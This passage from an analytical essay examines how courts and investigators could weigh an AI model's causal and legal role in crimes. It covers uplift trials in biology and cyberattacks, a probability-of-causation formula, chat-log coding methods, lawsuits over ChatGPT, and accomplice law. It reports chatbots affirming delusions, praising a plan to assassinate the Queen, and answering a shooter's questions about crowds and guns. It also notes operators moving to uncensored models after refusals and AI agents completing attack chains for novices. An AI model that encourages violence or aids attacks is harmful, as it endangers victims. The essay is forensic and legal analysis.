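The results for smaller steps look a little better for the models. In the group with models, 68.8 percent succeeded in growing cells, against 55.3 percent without, a difference that just missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference was significant, at 79.7 against 62.5 percent. The group with models also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 task stages Hong and colleagues tracked. When they pooled all five tasks after the trial, they estimated that models multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42,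 with a 95 percent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

This null result is weak evidence even about the models of mid-2025. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without models and 40 percent with them. Since so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The result is even weaker evidence about later models. The participants with models used chatbots, which often gave them incorrect DNA sequences, and 40 percent of them never uploaded an image for analysis. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Better models, more practised users or agents connected to laboratory software could change the result, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it as a worst-case estimate. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real operator would have to do.

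The type of task also matters. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered biology questions on a computer with access to several models. A table in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists the result as a 4.16-fold increase in accuracy. The laboratory trial used some of the same models, so much of the gap between the two results probably comes from the difference between answering a question and getting an experiment to work. A crime with physical steps is more like the laboratory trial, while a break-in carried out entirely on computers is more like the question-answering study.

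The best evidence for computer crime comes from *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), which reports a randomised trial that the research organisation RAND ran for the UK's AI Security Institute. Between September 2025 and January 2026, RAND gave 157 people practice attacks, and half of them could use AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The exercises included three complete attack chains, and the differences in completion between the two groups were generally not statistically significant. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI.

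On the easiest chain, AI access raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical backgrounds. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants, though these differences were not significant either. AI helped most on the first questions in each chain, so its main effect may have been to get novices started and keep them trying. Half of the participants with AI had at least one request refused by a model, which probably reduced the measured effect somewhat.

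These results were out of date within months. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to Claude Code running two models available in April 2026. The agent solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, with simple prompts that contained no meaningful cybersecurity knowledge. The human participants had eight hours. The demonstration had no new control group, and the targets were passive systems that nobody was defending. But almost nobody in the earlier trial had solved the harder chains, so the agent clearly made a large difference, even without a precise estimate. An expert who cited the 2025 trial in a case about a 2026 agent would seriously mislead the court.

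### From a group's success rate to one crime

An experimental trial describes a group, but a court usually has one operator in front of it. The two are connected by the probability of causation, which is the chance that a harm that followed an exposure (here, the use of a model) would not have occurred without that exposure.

Suppose 100 operators attack companies like the freight company with a model's help, and 20 succeed. A good trial shows that only 5 of 100 similar people would have succeeded without the model. If the model never causes anyone to fail who would otherwise have succeeded, those 5 are among the 20. The other 15 needed the model. Someone who picks one of the 20 successful attacks at random therefore has a 15 in 20, or 75 percent, chance of picking one that needed the model. In general:

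probability of causation = (p1 − p0) / p1

If 15 of the 100 would have succeeded without the model, the same calculation gives (20 − 15)/20, or 25 percent. The model's users succeed equally often in both examples, and only the baseline differs.

The calculation rests on three assumptions:

- The people without the model show what the people with it would have done.
- The model never turns a success into a failure.
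- Nothing known about this operator sets them apart from the rest of the group.

Models sometimes break the second assumption by giving wrong answers. Suppose that 3 of the 5 people who could have succeeded alone fail with the model because it misleads them. Then only 2 of the 20 successes would have happened anyway, and the other 18, or 90 percent, needed the model. If the other two assumptions hold, the formula therefore gives a minimum for the share of successes that needed the model.

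In an ordinary civil claim in a common-law country, the claimant must show that causation is more likely than not. The formula exceeds one half exactly when p1 is more than twice p0, which is why lawyers speak of a doubled risk. Some American courts have used this threshold in cases about drugs and toxic chemicals. If p1 is 20 percent, the claimant passes when p0 is 5 percent, because the risk has quadrupled, but fails when p0 is 15 percent, because the risk has risen by only a third.

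A small trial may settle little, and the interval around the pooled estimate from Hong and colleagues is wide enough that a lawyer for either side could find a useful figure in it. The estimated ratio of 1.42 corresponds to a probability of causation of about 30 percent. The upper end of the interval, 2.62, corresponds to 62 percent, while the lower end means that the model hindered more than it helped.

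Differences in percentage points are also easy to misread. The 18-point gain among novices in the RAND trial would give a probability of causation of 78 percent if completion rose from 5 to 23 percent, but only 23 percent if it rose from 60 to 78. The formula can't be applied to the 4.16-fold gain in accuracy on biology questions, because that figure measures correct answers, not the chance of completing a crime.

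### What breaks the inference

Criminals choose whether to use a model, which breaks the first assumption unless the comparison comes from a randomised trial. In one competition run by Hack The Box, a cybersecurity training company, 87 of 120 teams with AI agents completed at least one challenge, as did 441 of 958 teams without them. (The company gives the first share as 73.3 percent, but 87 of 120 is 72.5 percent.) From these figures, the formula would give a probability of causation of about 37 percent. But the teams apparently decided for themselves whether to use agents, and those that did may have been better to begin with. Among criminals, the bias could run the other way if those who turn to a model are mostly people who are stuck.

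Trials also usually compare having AI with having none, while a claim against a developer concerns that developer's model. Suppose operators succeed 20 percent of the time with the model in question, 5 percent with only a search engine, and 18 percent with a rival's model. For an operator who succeeded, the probability that the crime would have failed without any AI is 75 percent. If that operator would have switched to the rival's model, the probability that the crime would have failed without this particular model is only 10 percent. Hong and colleagues let participants use three companies' models freely, so their results could not be attributed to one company even if the effect had been large.

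The formula also treats an outcome as something that either happens or does not, so it poorly fits claims that a model added "only" speed or scale. In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data for extortion, potentially from at least 17 organisations in a month. Anthropic wrote that such attacks would be more difficult and time-consuming to carry out by hand. Suppose that without Claude the criminal could have attacked only 3 of the 17 in that time, so that the added scale accounts for the other 14. If nothing shows which 3 would have been attacked anyway, each victim had a 14 in 17 chance, or 82 percent, of escaping attack that month without Claude.

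Speed can matter in the same way. If the freight company had been due to repair its website the next morning, an attack one day later would have failed. An investigator therefore needs to know what the victim was about to do as well as what the operator could do.

### Skill and the limits of averages

Drawing on prompt logs collected by Talos, Biasini reports that an operator's existing skill largely determines what they can accomplish with AI. Unskilled operators built malicious projects that technically worked but did little and were hard to improve, while skilled operators used the same kind of models to build sophisticated tools.

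The competition results fit this pattern. According to IT Brief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026), AI-assisted elite teams completed up to 4.1 times as many tasks, while less-skilled teams had weaker results. In the RAND trial, however, novices seemed to gain more than technical participants. Task difficulty may explain the disagreement. Skilled people can often do an easy task without help, which leaves more room for novices to improve, while on a hard task a novice may fail even with a chatbot. Biasini's finding also concerns what people achieved with AI, not how much they gained from it, and the best operators might have built something impressive without a model.

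Suppose half the operators in the 20-against-5 example are novices and half are skilled. The same averages can come from very different effects:

| Success rate | Novices | Skilled operators | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the model | 1% | 9% | 5% |
| With a model that helps only novices | 31% | 9% | 20% |
| With a model that helps only skilled operators | 1% | 39% | 20% |

If the model helps only novices, the probability of causation is 97 percent for a novice who succeeds and zero for a skilled operator. If it helps only skilled operators, the probability is zero for the novice and 77 percent for the skilled operator. The average of 75 percent is correct in both cases but could badly mislead a court about a particular novice. Results broken down by skill would help, but dividing a trial of 150 participants this way soon leaves too few people in each group.

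### Testing a single case

An investigator can often judge whether the crime would have happened without the model more accurately from the operator's own history than from a group average. The most important facts are what the operator had tried before, where they got stuck, and what they could have used instead of the model.

Earlier attempts, such as old code, previous break-ins, failed logins or questions on forums, are the best evidence of what the operator could do alone. Only work from before the operator had access to a model shows unaided skill. The finished attack is no longer a good guide, because a polished attack may now come from someone who could not have explained it. Anthropic warns that sophistication has stopped being a reliable signal of who is behind an operation.

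Timestamps can show where the operator got stuck. If the operator failed at the same step on four nights, asked a model about it and succeeded ten minutes later, they very probably succeeded because of the model. An operator who asks about every step without trying any first may just be saving effort. The investigator should also check that the operator used the model's answer, since people sometimes solve a problem another way while they wait.

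To find out what else the operator could have used, the investigator looks for other AI accounts, installed tools, money, and people who might have helped. A refusal or a ban is especially informative because it takes the model away, and records may show what the operator did next. The operator in the Talos collection who switched to an uncensored model, for example, had a substitute available.

In a much larger case that OpenAI found, a person linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against the Japanese prime minister, and the model refused. The same user later asked ChatGPT to edit status reports, which suggested to OpenAI that the campaign had gone ahead without its model. The wider effort seemed to involve at least hundreds of staff and AI models running on its own computers. The refusal apparently did not prevent the campaign, although officials may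 exaggerate in status reports. It may still have delayed the campaign or made it less effective.

In another case, Anthropic banned accounts belonging to a North Korean hacking campaign before the accounts sent any prompts. Anthropic writes that this may have kept the attackers from using Claude to improve their operation. It also cites outside research showing that the campaign went on to compromise more than 140 victims. The attackers evidently did not need Claude for those attacks, although they may have used a different model. Nobody knows how many victims there would have been with Claude's help.

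In the freight company case, suppose the laptop shows three failed attempts on other companies in the previous month. Each failed at the company's website, the same kind of obstacle the model later got past. The laptop holds no scanning program and no trace of another AI account. An investigator could reasonably conclude that the operator would not have broken in that night without a model. It is less certain that the operator needed this particular model, because opening an account with another developer takes a few minutes. The evidence that this model was necessary would be much stronger if the operator had already tried a rival model on the same website and failed.

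Going through a crime step by step also shows which steps did not need AI. *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (The Record, 2026) reports that hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October 2026, and that the FBI blamed North Korea. Binance's own investigation described months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool, according to a November 2026 report in Futurism. Ori Segal, a security executive quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), argued that the hijacked tool, which belonged to Binance, was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI.

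Segal's argument is a strong reply to anyone who credits the whole theft to AI, but it leaves open whether the theft would have happened without the tool. If the attackers needed the tool for even one essential step, it was a but-for cause, however ordinary the other steps were. An investigator would have to find out what the hijacked tool gave the attackers and whether they could have got it another way. Attackers who could spend months on fake interviews probably had the patience to look for another way. The comparison is also unusual because it means imagining the theft without the victim's AI.

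## Assessing advice and encouragement in chat logs

In some crimes, the model's only role is to converse with the operator. Suppose the operator in the freight company case asks a chatbot questions for a week, without connecting it to any other system, then breaks into the company's warehouse alone with a crowbar. A stage table would show zero for the model's share of execution in every row. The model might still have chosen the night or talked the operator into the break-in, and the conversation is the main evidence of whether it did.

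The investigator has to code the conversation by giving each exchange (a question and its answer) labels from a fixed list, because counting messages isn't enough to assess the model's contribution. Four labels cover most of what a conversation can contribute to a crime: general information, advice tailored to the plan, encouragement or reinforcement of a false belief, and a missed chance to refuse, warn or alert someone. An exchange can have several labels, though most will have none. The investigator should also mark replies that worked against the crime, such as refusals and suggestions to get help.

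### The four labels

General information is an answer that anyone who asked the question would have received. An explanation of how alarms work is general information if it uses nothing the burglar has revealed about the plan. Whether the burglar could have found the same facts with a search engine affects how much difference the answer made, but not whether it counts as general information. An answer can influence only choices the person has not yet made, so the investigator compares the chat's timestamps with purchases, journeys and messages to other people. The plan probably came before the answer if the question already contains details that only a plan would supply, or if a receipt shows that the burglar had bought the crowbar days earlier.

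Tailored advice uses the person's own target, means or timetable. For example, a burglar describes a guard's shifts and the chatbot recommends Thursday. For each element of the plan, the investigator should check whether the person or the model mentioned it first in the log. If the burglar wrote "I'm going on Thursday" and asked for reassurance, the choice came before the answer. If the burglar had settled on Saturday and changed to Thursday an hour after the answer, the answer very probably influenced the plan. Some chatbots carry facts from one conversation into the next, so a transcript may not contain everything the model used, and the investigator also needs the account's saved memory.

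Encouragement includes praising the plan, supplying reasons for it, and treating a mistaken belief as true. For example, the chatbot encourages the burglar if it agrees with their mistaken belief that the freight company's owner stole their wages. Sympathy for someone's distress is not encouragement, though the two are hard to separate when the distress comes with a grievance. One reply rarely shows much, so the investigator should look for a series of replies over which the person becomes more certain or starts repeating details that the model added. Diaries and emails from before the first chat can show that the person already held the belief. If the belief grew stronger during the chats, it may have done so for other reasons.

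Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026) describes a lawsuit in which a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged her ex-boyfriend's delusions and helped him write false clinical-style reports about her. An investigator could compare such reports with what the user typed to see which claims came from the model.

A missed chance is an omission. The conversation shows what the person had revealed by a given moment, but not what the model or the developer could have done about it, which depends on automated flags, reviewers' notes and the policy in force that day. Evidence of an older plan weakens a claim that the model gave someone the idea, but strengthens a claim that there was something to notice. Timing determines which response could have helped. An alert months before a crime might lead to a police visit, while a few minutes before, a refusal is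 probably the only response that could matter.

The table applies the labels to three cases.

| Contribution | Florida State University | Tumbler Ridge | North Carolina |
|---|---|---|---|
| General information | Shown in the log | Unknown | Reportedly shown in the plaintiff's screenshots |
| Tailored advice | Some answers about the named campus; more alleged | Alleged | Alleged |
| Encouragement or false belief | Alleged; reporters' excerpts show sympathy | Unknown | Alleged; one approving reply in the screenshots |
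| Missed chance | Likely in the last two hours | Strong evidence, from before the attack | Depends on how the chatbot should have read her questions |

### Florida State University, April 2025

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded several others at Florida State University in Tallahassee. The accused, a student there, has pleaded not guilty (Martin, 2026, *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*). The trial has moved to June 2027, so a jury has yet to hear the evidence (Chaney, 2026, *Campus community waiting for closure after another FSU shooting trial delay*).

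Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* reports an allegation by Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, that ChatGPT advised the gunman on which gun to use, which ammunition went with it and when to go to campus to encounter more people. Martin reports that the authorities also mentioned advice about the location. Madison Askins, a wounded bystander, goes further in *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026), filed in July, alleging that the gunman could not have carried out the attack without ChatGPT. A widow's complaint, described in Digital Watch's *OpenAI sued over alleged ChatGPT role in Florida State University shooting*, alleges that ChatGPT endorsed the gunman's delusions and convinced him that change can require violence.

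The log is unusually full, with more than 13,000 messages going back to March 2024, according to a Florida Phoenix article republished by Orlando Weekly. The student asked about homework, clothes and weight loss almost daily. In the two hours before the shooting, he asked how the country would react to a shooting at the university, how many victims it would take to get news coverage, how to operate his guns, and when the student union was busiest. His last question, about operating one of the guns, came three minutes before the attack.

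Checking whether the user or the model mentioned a detail first weakens part of the attorney general's account. According to Askins's complaint, the student uploaded photographs of the guns and ammunition for ChatGPT to identify. He seems to have had them before asking about them, which fits poorly with the claim that ChatGPT told him which gun to use. He also named the student union himself.

ChatGPT did tell him the busy period, and the shooting fell within it. This was general information that ChatGPT would also have given a student hoping to avoid the lunch queue, and someone who studied there may have known it already. Its possible effect also depends on when he asked. According to the complaint, he was in a campus garage at about 11 a.m., nearly an hour before the shooting. If he asked before setting off, the answer could have affected when he came, but if he asked in the garage, it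 could only have affected how long he waited. The Florida Phoenix places the question only within a two-hour span.

A few exchanges come closer to tailored advice. The answers about news coverage discussed his own university, and ChatGPT at one point asked what he planned to use a gun for and offered to recommend a suitable one. The final answer before the attack may have contributed little to the injuries. According to the complaint, the gun he had asked about failed to fire, and he went back to his car for his other gun.

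The published evidence of encouragement is weak. WKMG's *FSU shooting suspect used ChatGPT to help plan fatal attack* (2026) reports that ChatGPT tried to console the suspect, suggested a counsellor and mentioned a crisis hotline. Neither WKMG nor the Florida Phoenix prints a reply that urges violence, though the widow's lawyers may be relying on other messages. Askins's complaint also cites a version of ChatGPT that OpenAI withdrew for being too flattering. OpenAI released that version in late April 2025, after the shooting, so it can't have produced the replies the suspect read beforehand.

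The evidence that ChatGPT missed a chance to stop answering is stronger. During those two hours the student asked about victims, guns and crowds at a named university, and ChatGPT kept answering. OpenAI's defence that the answers were publicly available and did not encourage harm does not address this failure to stop. On that point, Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports OpenAI's argument that it could not have known what he planned.

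OpenAI told the Florida Phoenix that it identified the account after learning of the shooting, but it did not answer questions about how its reporting system is set up. It is therefore unclear whether anything flagged the account beforehand. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) lists what prosecutors have demanded, including OpenAI's policies on users' threats since March 2024 and the dates of any changes. Those documents would show what OpenAI expected its staff to do on the day of the shooting, which the chat log cannot show.

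### Tumbler Ridge, February 2026

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a school, and then apparently died by suicide. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School* (2026) reports that teachers, students and a principal allege OpenAI's automated system flagged the suspect's account about eight months earlier for "gun violence activity and attack planning". They also allege that a safety team recommended sending the chats to the police, and that OpenAI's leaders rejected the recommendation and closed the account. Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting* reports that the province makes the same allegation about the rejected recommendation.

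OpenAI accepts part of this. It told Canadian authorities that it had banned the suspect, who then opened another account, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, has publicly apologised for not reporting the first account. Part of the dispute is over who decided not to report it. The lawsuits name Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, but Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, says it is "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the "original referral decision". Kwon's wording suggests that OpenAI considered a referral, but it doesn't show what the safety team recommended.

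An investigator would need the messages themselves to assign any of the first three labels. Jay Edelson, a lawyer for the plaintiffs, described ChatGPT as technology that "is helping plan murders", but that is an allegation, not evidence from the logs. The "attack planning" flag records only how the system classified the user's activity, and the model might have refused every request. If the school, the date and the weapons first appear in the second account, the flagged messages were an early sign of a plan that was still unformed. If the second account contains nothing about violence, the suspect may have finished planning somewhere else.

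The evidence for a missed chance is stronger than in Florida, because OpenAI reviewed the account long before the attack. An investigator would still need to know how many other accounts the same team wanted to refer that year, because a recommendation to refer this user is a much more serious warning if it was one of ten than if it was one of thousands. It is also uncertain what the police would have done with chats that were eight months old by the day of the shooting.

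### North Carolina, November 2026

James Gates sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court on 5 November 2026. According to Daily Pioneer's *US man sues OpenAI*, Gates alleges that ChatGPT reinforced his wife's mistaken beliefs that he was spying on her and planned to leave her with nothing, and then helped her plan to poison him. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* adds that the complaint describes a "personalized plan" for killing him and getting away with it. Tom's Guide's *Man sues OpenAI alleging ChatGPT helped his wife try to murder him* identifies the model as GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since retired.

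The crime in this case is only alleged. Prosecutors charged his wife with attempted murder in 2025 but dropped the case in April 2026, citing insufficient evidence. The headline of Hindustan Times' *'She didn't act alone'* (2026) quotes a phrase that presupposes her guilt. The labels can describe what the chatbot wrote, but they can't show that it contributed to a poisoning until someone proves there was a poisoning.

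The log evidence consists of screenshots that Gates filed, which reportedly show answers about how dangerous a poison is and how someone might hide it. One reply, which looks like encouragement, assured her that she was asking "for exactly the right reason". But according to the complaint, she had said she was asking to protect herself because her husband might poison her. If she meant this, the chatbot was reassuring a frightened person. It is also possible that she used the fear as a pretext to deceive the chatbot, in which case the question is whether it should have detected the deception. Gates's theory is that earlier chats had strengthened a false fear. Testing this would require the older conversations, along with texts or emails that show when her suspicions began.

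The conversations about poison could not have contributed to Gates's illness if they took place after it began. Gates found a handwritten note about poisons in September 2025, months after falling ill. The note also contained reminders to clear the conversations and log out of ChatGPT, so the screenshots may show only what was left after a deletion. OpenAI says that it banned the user and gave information to the police. It may hold a fuller record, but its public reply does not cover what the chatbot wrote.

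### What a log leaves out

A chat log records what a person typed, which may not be what they believed. People test chatbots, make up stories and ask questions on behalf of others. The Florida student asked about a terrorist bomber in 1990s America, but he also asked about terrorist plots in a video game and about alternative histories of two wars. Statements to friends, or actions such as buying a weapon, are better evidence of intent.

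A log also doesn't show what the person learned elsewhere. The same advice might appear earlier in the person's search history, library records or conversations with another chatbot. Even showing that the person read an answer takes some inference. About a minute after one answer on news coverage, the student in Florida asked a narrower version of the same question about his own university. That suggests he had read the answer, but not that it changed his mind about anything.

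### Excerpts that one side chose

Nearly everything the public knows about these conversations comes from selected material. WBBJ's *Alleged Florida State shooter used ChatGPT to plan attack, victim's attorneys claim* reports that court records in the Florida case list more than 270 OpenAI photos and ChatGPT conversations as exhibits. Prosecutors choose exhibits to prove that a person planned a killing, so the exhibits will make the chats look like planning.

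Readers of the same log can also disagree about how supportive the model was. WKMG reports that ChatGPT suggested a counsellor and a hotline "at times". Askins's complaint alleges that it mentioned a hotline only twice, despite many questions about suicide. Both descriptions may be accurate, but they leave different impressions.

Companies also select evidence from chat logs. In a case about a 16-year-old's suicide, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) quotes OpenAI's argument that a "full reading of his chat history" shows that ChatGPT did not cause the death. OpenAI says that the chatbot directed the boy to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described risk factors from years before he used it. The older risk factors are relevant to whether his suicidal thoughts began before he used ChatGPT. But the number of referrals doesn't show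 what ChatGPT said in its other replies, a few of which could have done serious harm.

An investigator can reduce this problem by choosing the selection rule before reading the logs. One reasonable rule is to code every exchange in the last month, every exchange that mentions the victim or the means, and a random sample of the rest. The report should give the total number of messages and print each quoted answer with the question before it. In the North Carolina case, a screenshot that cut off the wife's stated reason for asking would be badly misleading.

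### Hindsight

Anyone who reads a killer's messages after the crime knows which questions mattered. The student's question about how the country would react more likely came from a plan he already had, though WKMG writes that it "appears to set off a plan". The Florida Phoenix places the question about two hours before the shooting, and WKMG itself reports that he had been asking about earlier school shootings since March.

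Knowing that an attack followed also makes harmless questions look sinister. Lior (2026) points out in *AI is already helping people plan mass shootings* that even trained mental health professionals find violence hard to predict, and that chatbots have hundreds of millions of users. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, of whom 100 are planning an attack. A reviewer's test flags 90 of them, but also wrongly flags one in every 10,000 of the other users. Of the roughly 10,090 people flagged, fewer than 1 percent are planning an attack. Someone who later reads one attacker's log doesn't see the roughly 10,000 harmless users whom the same test would flag.

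Blind coding can partly correct for hindsight bias. The investigator cuts the attacker's log off at several points, mixes the pieces with logs from people who asked similar questions and hurt nobody, and hides the outcomes from at least two coders. If the coders can't pick out the attacker's log at a given point, it is unfair to say the danger was obvious by then. Coders would probably not pick out the Florida student's log from his questions about the bomber, nearly a year before the shooting. They probably would once it included his questions from the last morning, about victims at his own university and then about guns.

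## Applying the law of accomplices

Chat logs and command counts can show how an operator and a model divided the work, but a criminal court convicts or acquits rather than assigning percentages of guilt. When several parties contributed to a crime, courts use the law of complicity to decide which of them are guilty.

### What makes a person an accomplice

An accomplice is someone guilty of another's crime because they intentionally helped or encouraged it. The person who commits the crime is the principal. American and English courts look for a crime by a principal, an act of help or encouragement, and a guilty state of mind.

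An accomplice's guilt derives from the principal's crime. If someone lends a friend a crowbar to break into a warehouse and the borrower never attempts the burglary, the lender is not an accomplice to burglary, although a separate offence such as conspiracy may apply. If the borrower does break in and then disappears, prosecutors can still convict the lender.

Even a small act of help can make someone an accomplice. In *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), the US Supreme Court held that help with one part of a crime is enough, even if the helper had nothing to do with the rest. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) cites the English case *R v Giannetto* (1997) for an even lower threshold, under which a man who hears of a plan to kill his wife and answers "oh goody" has encouraged the murder.

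An accomplice's state of mind is usually the hardest part to prove. Section 2.06 of the Model Penal Code, a template that the American Law Institute published in 1962 and many states have partly adopted, requires "the purpose of promoting or facilitating" the crime. In Rosemond v. United States, the defendant had taken part in a drug deal at which somebody fired a gun. The Supreme Court held that the jury had to find that he knew about the gun early enough to walk away, because otherwise he had intended only an unarmed deal.

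From the mid-1980s, a person who joined in one crime could be guilty under English law of a companion's second, more serious crime merely because they had foreseen that it might happen. The UK Supreme Court abandoned that rule in *R v Jogee* (2016), holding that foresight is only evidence from which a jury may infer intention. Krook still uses the older rule when discussing a model that commits a more serious crime than its user wanted, and so overstates how easily an English court would convict the user.

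English law remains broader than the Model Penal Code in one respect, because a person can intend to help with a crime without caring whether it succeeds. In *National Coal Board v Gamble* (1959), a judge gave the example of someone who sells a gun knowing that the buyer will use it for murder, but who cares only about the money. That seller is an accomplice in England but may escape liability under the Model Penal Code, since the purpose was profit, though a jury could infer a criminal purpose from an unusually high price.

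### Why the size of the contribution does not matter

A person can be an accomplice even if their help was not a but-for cause of the crime. In the 1890s an Alabama judge named Tally learned that his relatives were chasing a man to kill him, and that someone had telegraphed the man a warning. Tally asked the telegraph office not to deliver it, and the pursuers killed the man. The state's supreme court ruled that Tally was an accomplice because his help made the killing easier, even if the man would probably have died without it.

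In *Jogee*, the UK Supreme Court likewise said that the prosecution does not have to prove that encouragement had an effect, because when a crowd cheers on an attacker, nobody can prove that any one voice mattered. The Model Penal Code extends accomplice liability to people who try to help and fail, provided that the principal commits the crime.

Sanford Kadish, an American scholar of criminal law, explained in *Complicity, Cause and Blame* (1985) why the law separates complicity from causation. The law regards a deliberate act as the person's own free choice. A spark causes a fire, but on this view nobody causes another adult to commit a burglary in the same sense, because the burglar could have decided against it. If guilt always required causation, everyone who helped would therefore escape liability because the burglar chose to act. Complicity makes helpers answer for a crime they did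 not cause in the ordinary way. This view of choice also explains why the test for contribution is weak. Nobody can rerun the burglar's decision without the encouragement, so Kadish argues that it is enough if the help or encouragement could have made a difference.

Suppose a model did 80 percent of the work in a crime. The operator is still guilty of the whole crime, as they would be if a human partner had done all the work on their instructions. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for practising lawyers, likewise argues that a model's involvement does not diminish the operator's liability, because a human accomplice's would not. The model's share of the work does not make anyone else guilty either, because it is not evidence of what anyone at the developer intended.

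Under the same rule, a developer that deliberately helped a criminal could not escape conviction by showing that a rival's model would have given the same help. That defence works well under the but-for test.

### Sentencing

The degree of participation matters at sentencing. German law sets a lower sentencing range for a person who only aided a crime than for the principal. English judges usually have the same range for both but treat a leading role as more serious than a minor one.

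The US Sentencing Guidelines raise the offence score by up to four levels for someone who led a criminal group, and lower it by up to four for someone who played a minimal part. Both adjustments depend on comparing "participants", meaning people who are criminally responsible for the offence. An operator who directs thirteen AI agents has no other participants to lead, so the increase for leading five or more people does not apply. A judge could still apply the increase by finding the operation "otherwise extensive", but under the official commentary that finding also depends on the number of people involved.

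The operator can't claim a minor role by arguing that the model did most of the work, because there is no other participant to compare with. An investigator's stage table could still affect the sentence a judge chooses within the range. Two considered approvals suggest more culpability than a vague instruction the operator forgot about, and weeks of unaided preparation suggest more commitment than an evening's conversation with a chatbot.

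### The operator

The attacker chose the freight company as the victim, approved the break-in and the copying, and demanded the money. A prosecutor can charge the attacker as the principal and treat the model as a tool, much like an ordinary program left running overnight.

If a court thought the model too independent to be a tool, it could reach the same result through the doctrine of innocent agency. An innocent agent is a person or thing without criminal intent that someone else uses to commit a crime. Krook illustrates the doctrine with *Saunders and Archer*, an English case from the 1570s. Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. Not knowing it was poisoned, she gave it to their child, who died. Saunders was guilty of murder although he had not handed the child the apple, and his wife was not guilty of any crime.

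Innocent agency fits Kadish's account. The wife made no informed choice to kill, so her act did not break the causal link between the poisoner and the death. An AI model makes no choice that the law recognises as free, even when it selects among many options, so its acts do not break the link between the operator and the theft. The wording of some statutes is harder to apply to a model. The Model Penal Code, for example, refers to causing an innocent "person" to act. The federal statute readily covers a model's acts because it applies to anyone who wilfully "causes an act to be done".

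Intention is the harder problem, because the operator must have had the state of mind that the crime requires, whether the model is a tool or an innocent agent. Krook imagines a user who tells an agent to "make me lots of money" and returns weeks later to find that it has set up an illegal pyramid scheme. The user neither wanted nor expected the scheme, and so is not guilty of an offence that requires intent to defraud, although keeping the money after learning its source could itself be a crime.

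Most real cases will fall between this user and the freight company's attacker. An operator who orders a theft and leaves the method to the model intends the theft, and does not need to know which weakness the model will use. The same reasoning probably applies to the water utility in the Mexican breach. The model chose the industrial equipment as a target, but the operator intended unauthorised access to the utility's network, and the attempted login was a further attempt at that kind of access.

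If the model steals from the wrong company, the operator's intention normally carries over to the actual victim, as Saunders's did to the child, but not to a different kind of harm. If the stolen files turned out to run a hospital's equipment and a patient died, the prosecutor would have to charge a separate offence, such as manslaughter.

The Saunders case shows the limit of a helper's liability. Archer recommended poison to Saunders and supplied it, but was not an accomplice to the child's murder because he had agreed to help kill only Saunders's wife.

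An AI agent can also hire people. Krook describes RentAHuman, a platform on which AI agents pay people to run errands, and imagines an agent dividing a crime into individually legal errands. A worker who knows about only one errand is also an innocent agent. English law requires an accomplice to know at least the essential facts that make the principal's conduct a crime. A worker who suspects the truth and deliberately avoids asking has a much weaker defence.

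### The model

Under present law, a model cannot be an accomplice or a principal because, as Krook explains, it is not a legal person, it cannot act in the legal sense, and courts do not recognise it as having a mind that could be guilty. In practice, prosecutors also have nobody to summon, and sentencing a model would have little effect.

A human who said what an AI model said to an offender would sometimes face serious criminal liability. Jaswant Singh Chail, who entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow in 2021, had told a companion chatbot on the app Replika that his purpose was to assassinate the Queen. It replied, "That's very wise." Krook thinks a person who said this would probably have been guilty as an accessory. Under *Giannetto*, the words were enough to count as encouragement, though a prosecutor would still have had to show that the speaker intended them that way.

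Because the model cannot be guilty, nobody can be an accomplice to its crime. A case against the developer as an accomplice must therefore rest on help given to the human operator. Conspiracy is similarly limited because it requires an agreement with another person. Two people who plan the freight company theft together have committed conspiracy before they start to carry it out, but an operator who makes the same plan with a model has not. A criminal who replaces human partners with AI agents therefore escapes a charge that prosecutors often find easier to prove.

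### The developer and its staff

Every large developer knows that some of its users commit crimes, and several publish reports about those crimes. An accomplice has to intend to help with a particular crime, and two recent US Supreme Court rulings show that general knowledge falls well short of that. Both cases were civil, but the Court decided them by drawing on the criminal law of aiding and abetting.

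In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed by an Islamic State gunman in an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Google and Facebook. They alleged that the companies knew the group was recruiting on their platforms and did too little to remove it. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the companies because they had offered the group the same service as everyone else, and nothing tied that service to the nightclub attack. In a passage quoted by Just Security, the Court wrote that aiding and abetting requires "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing".

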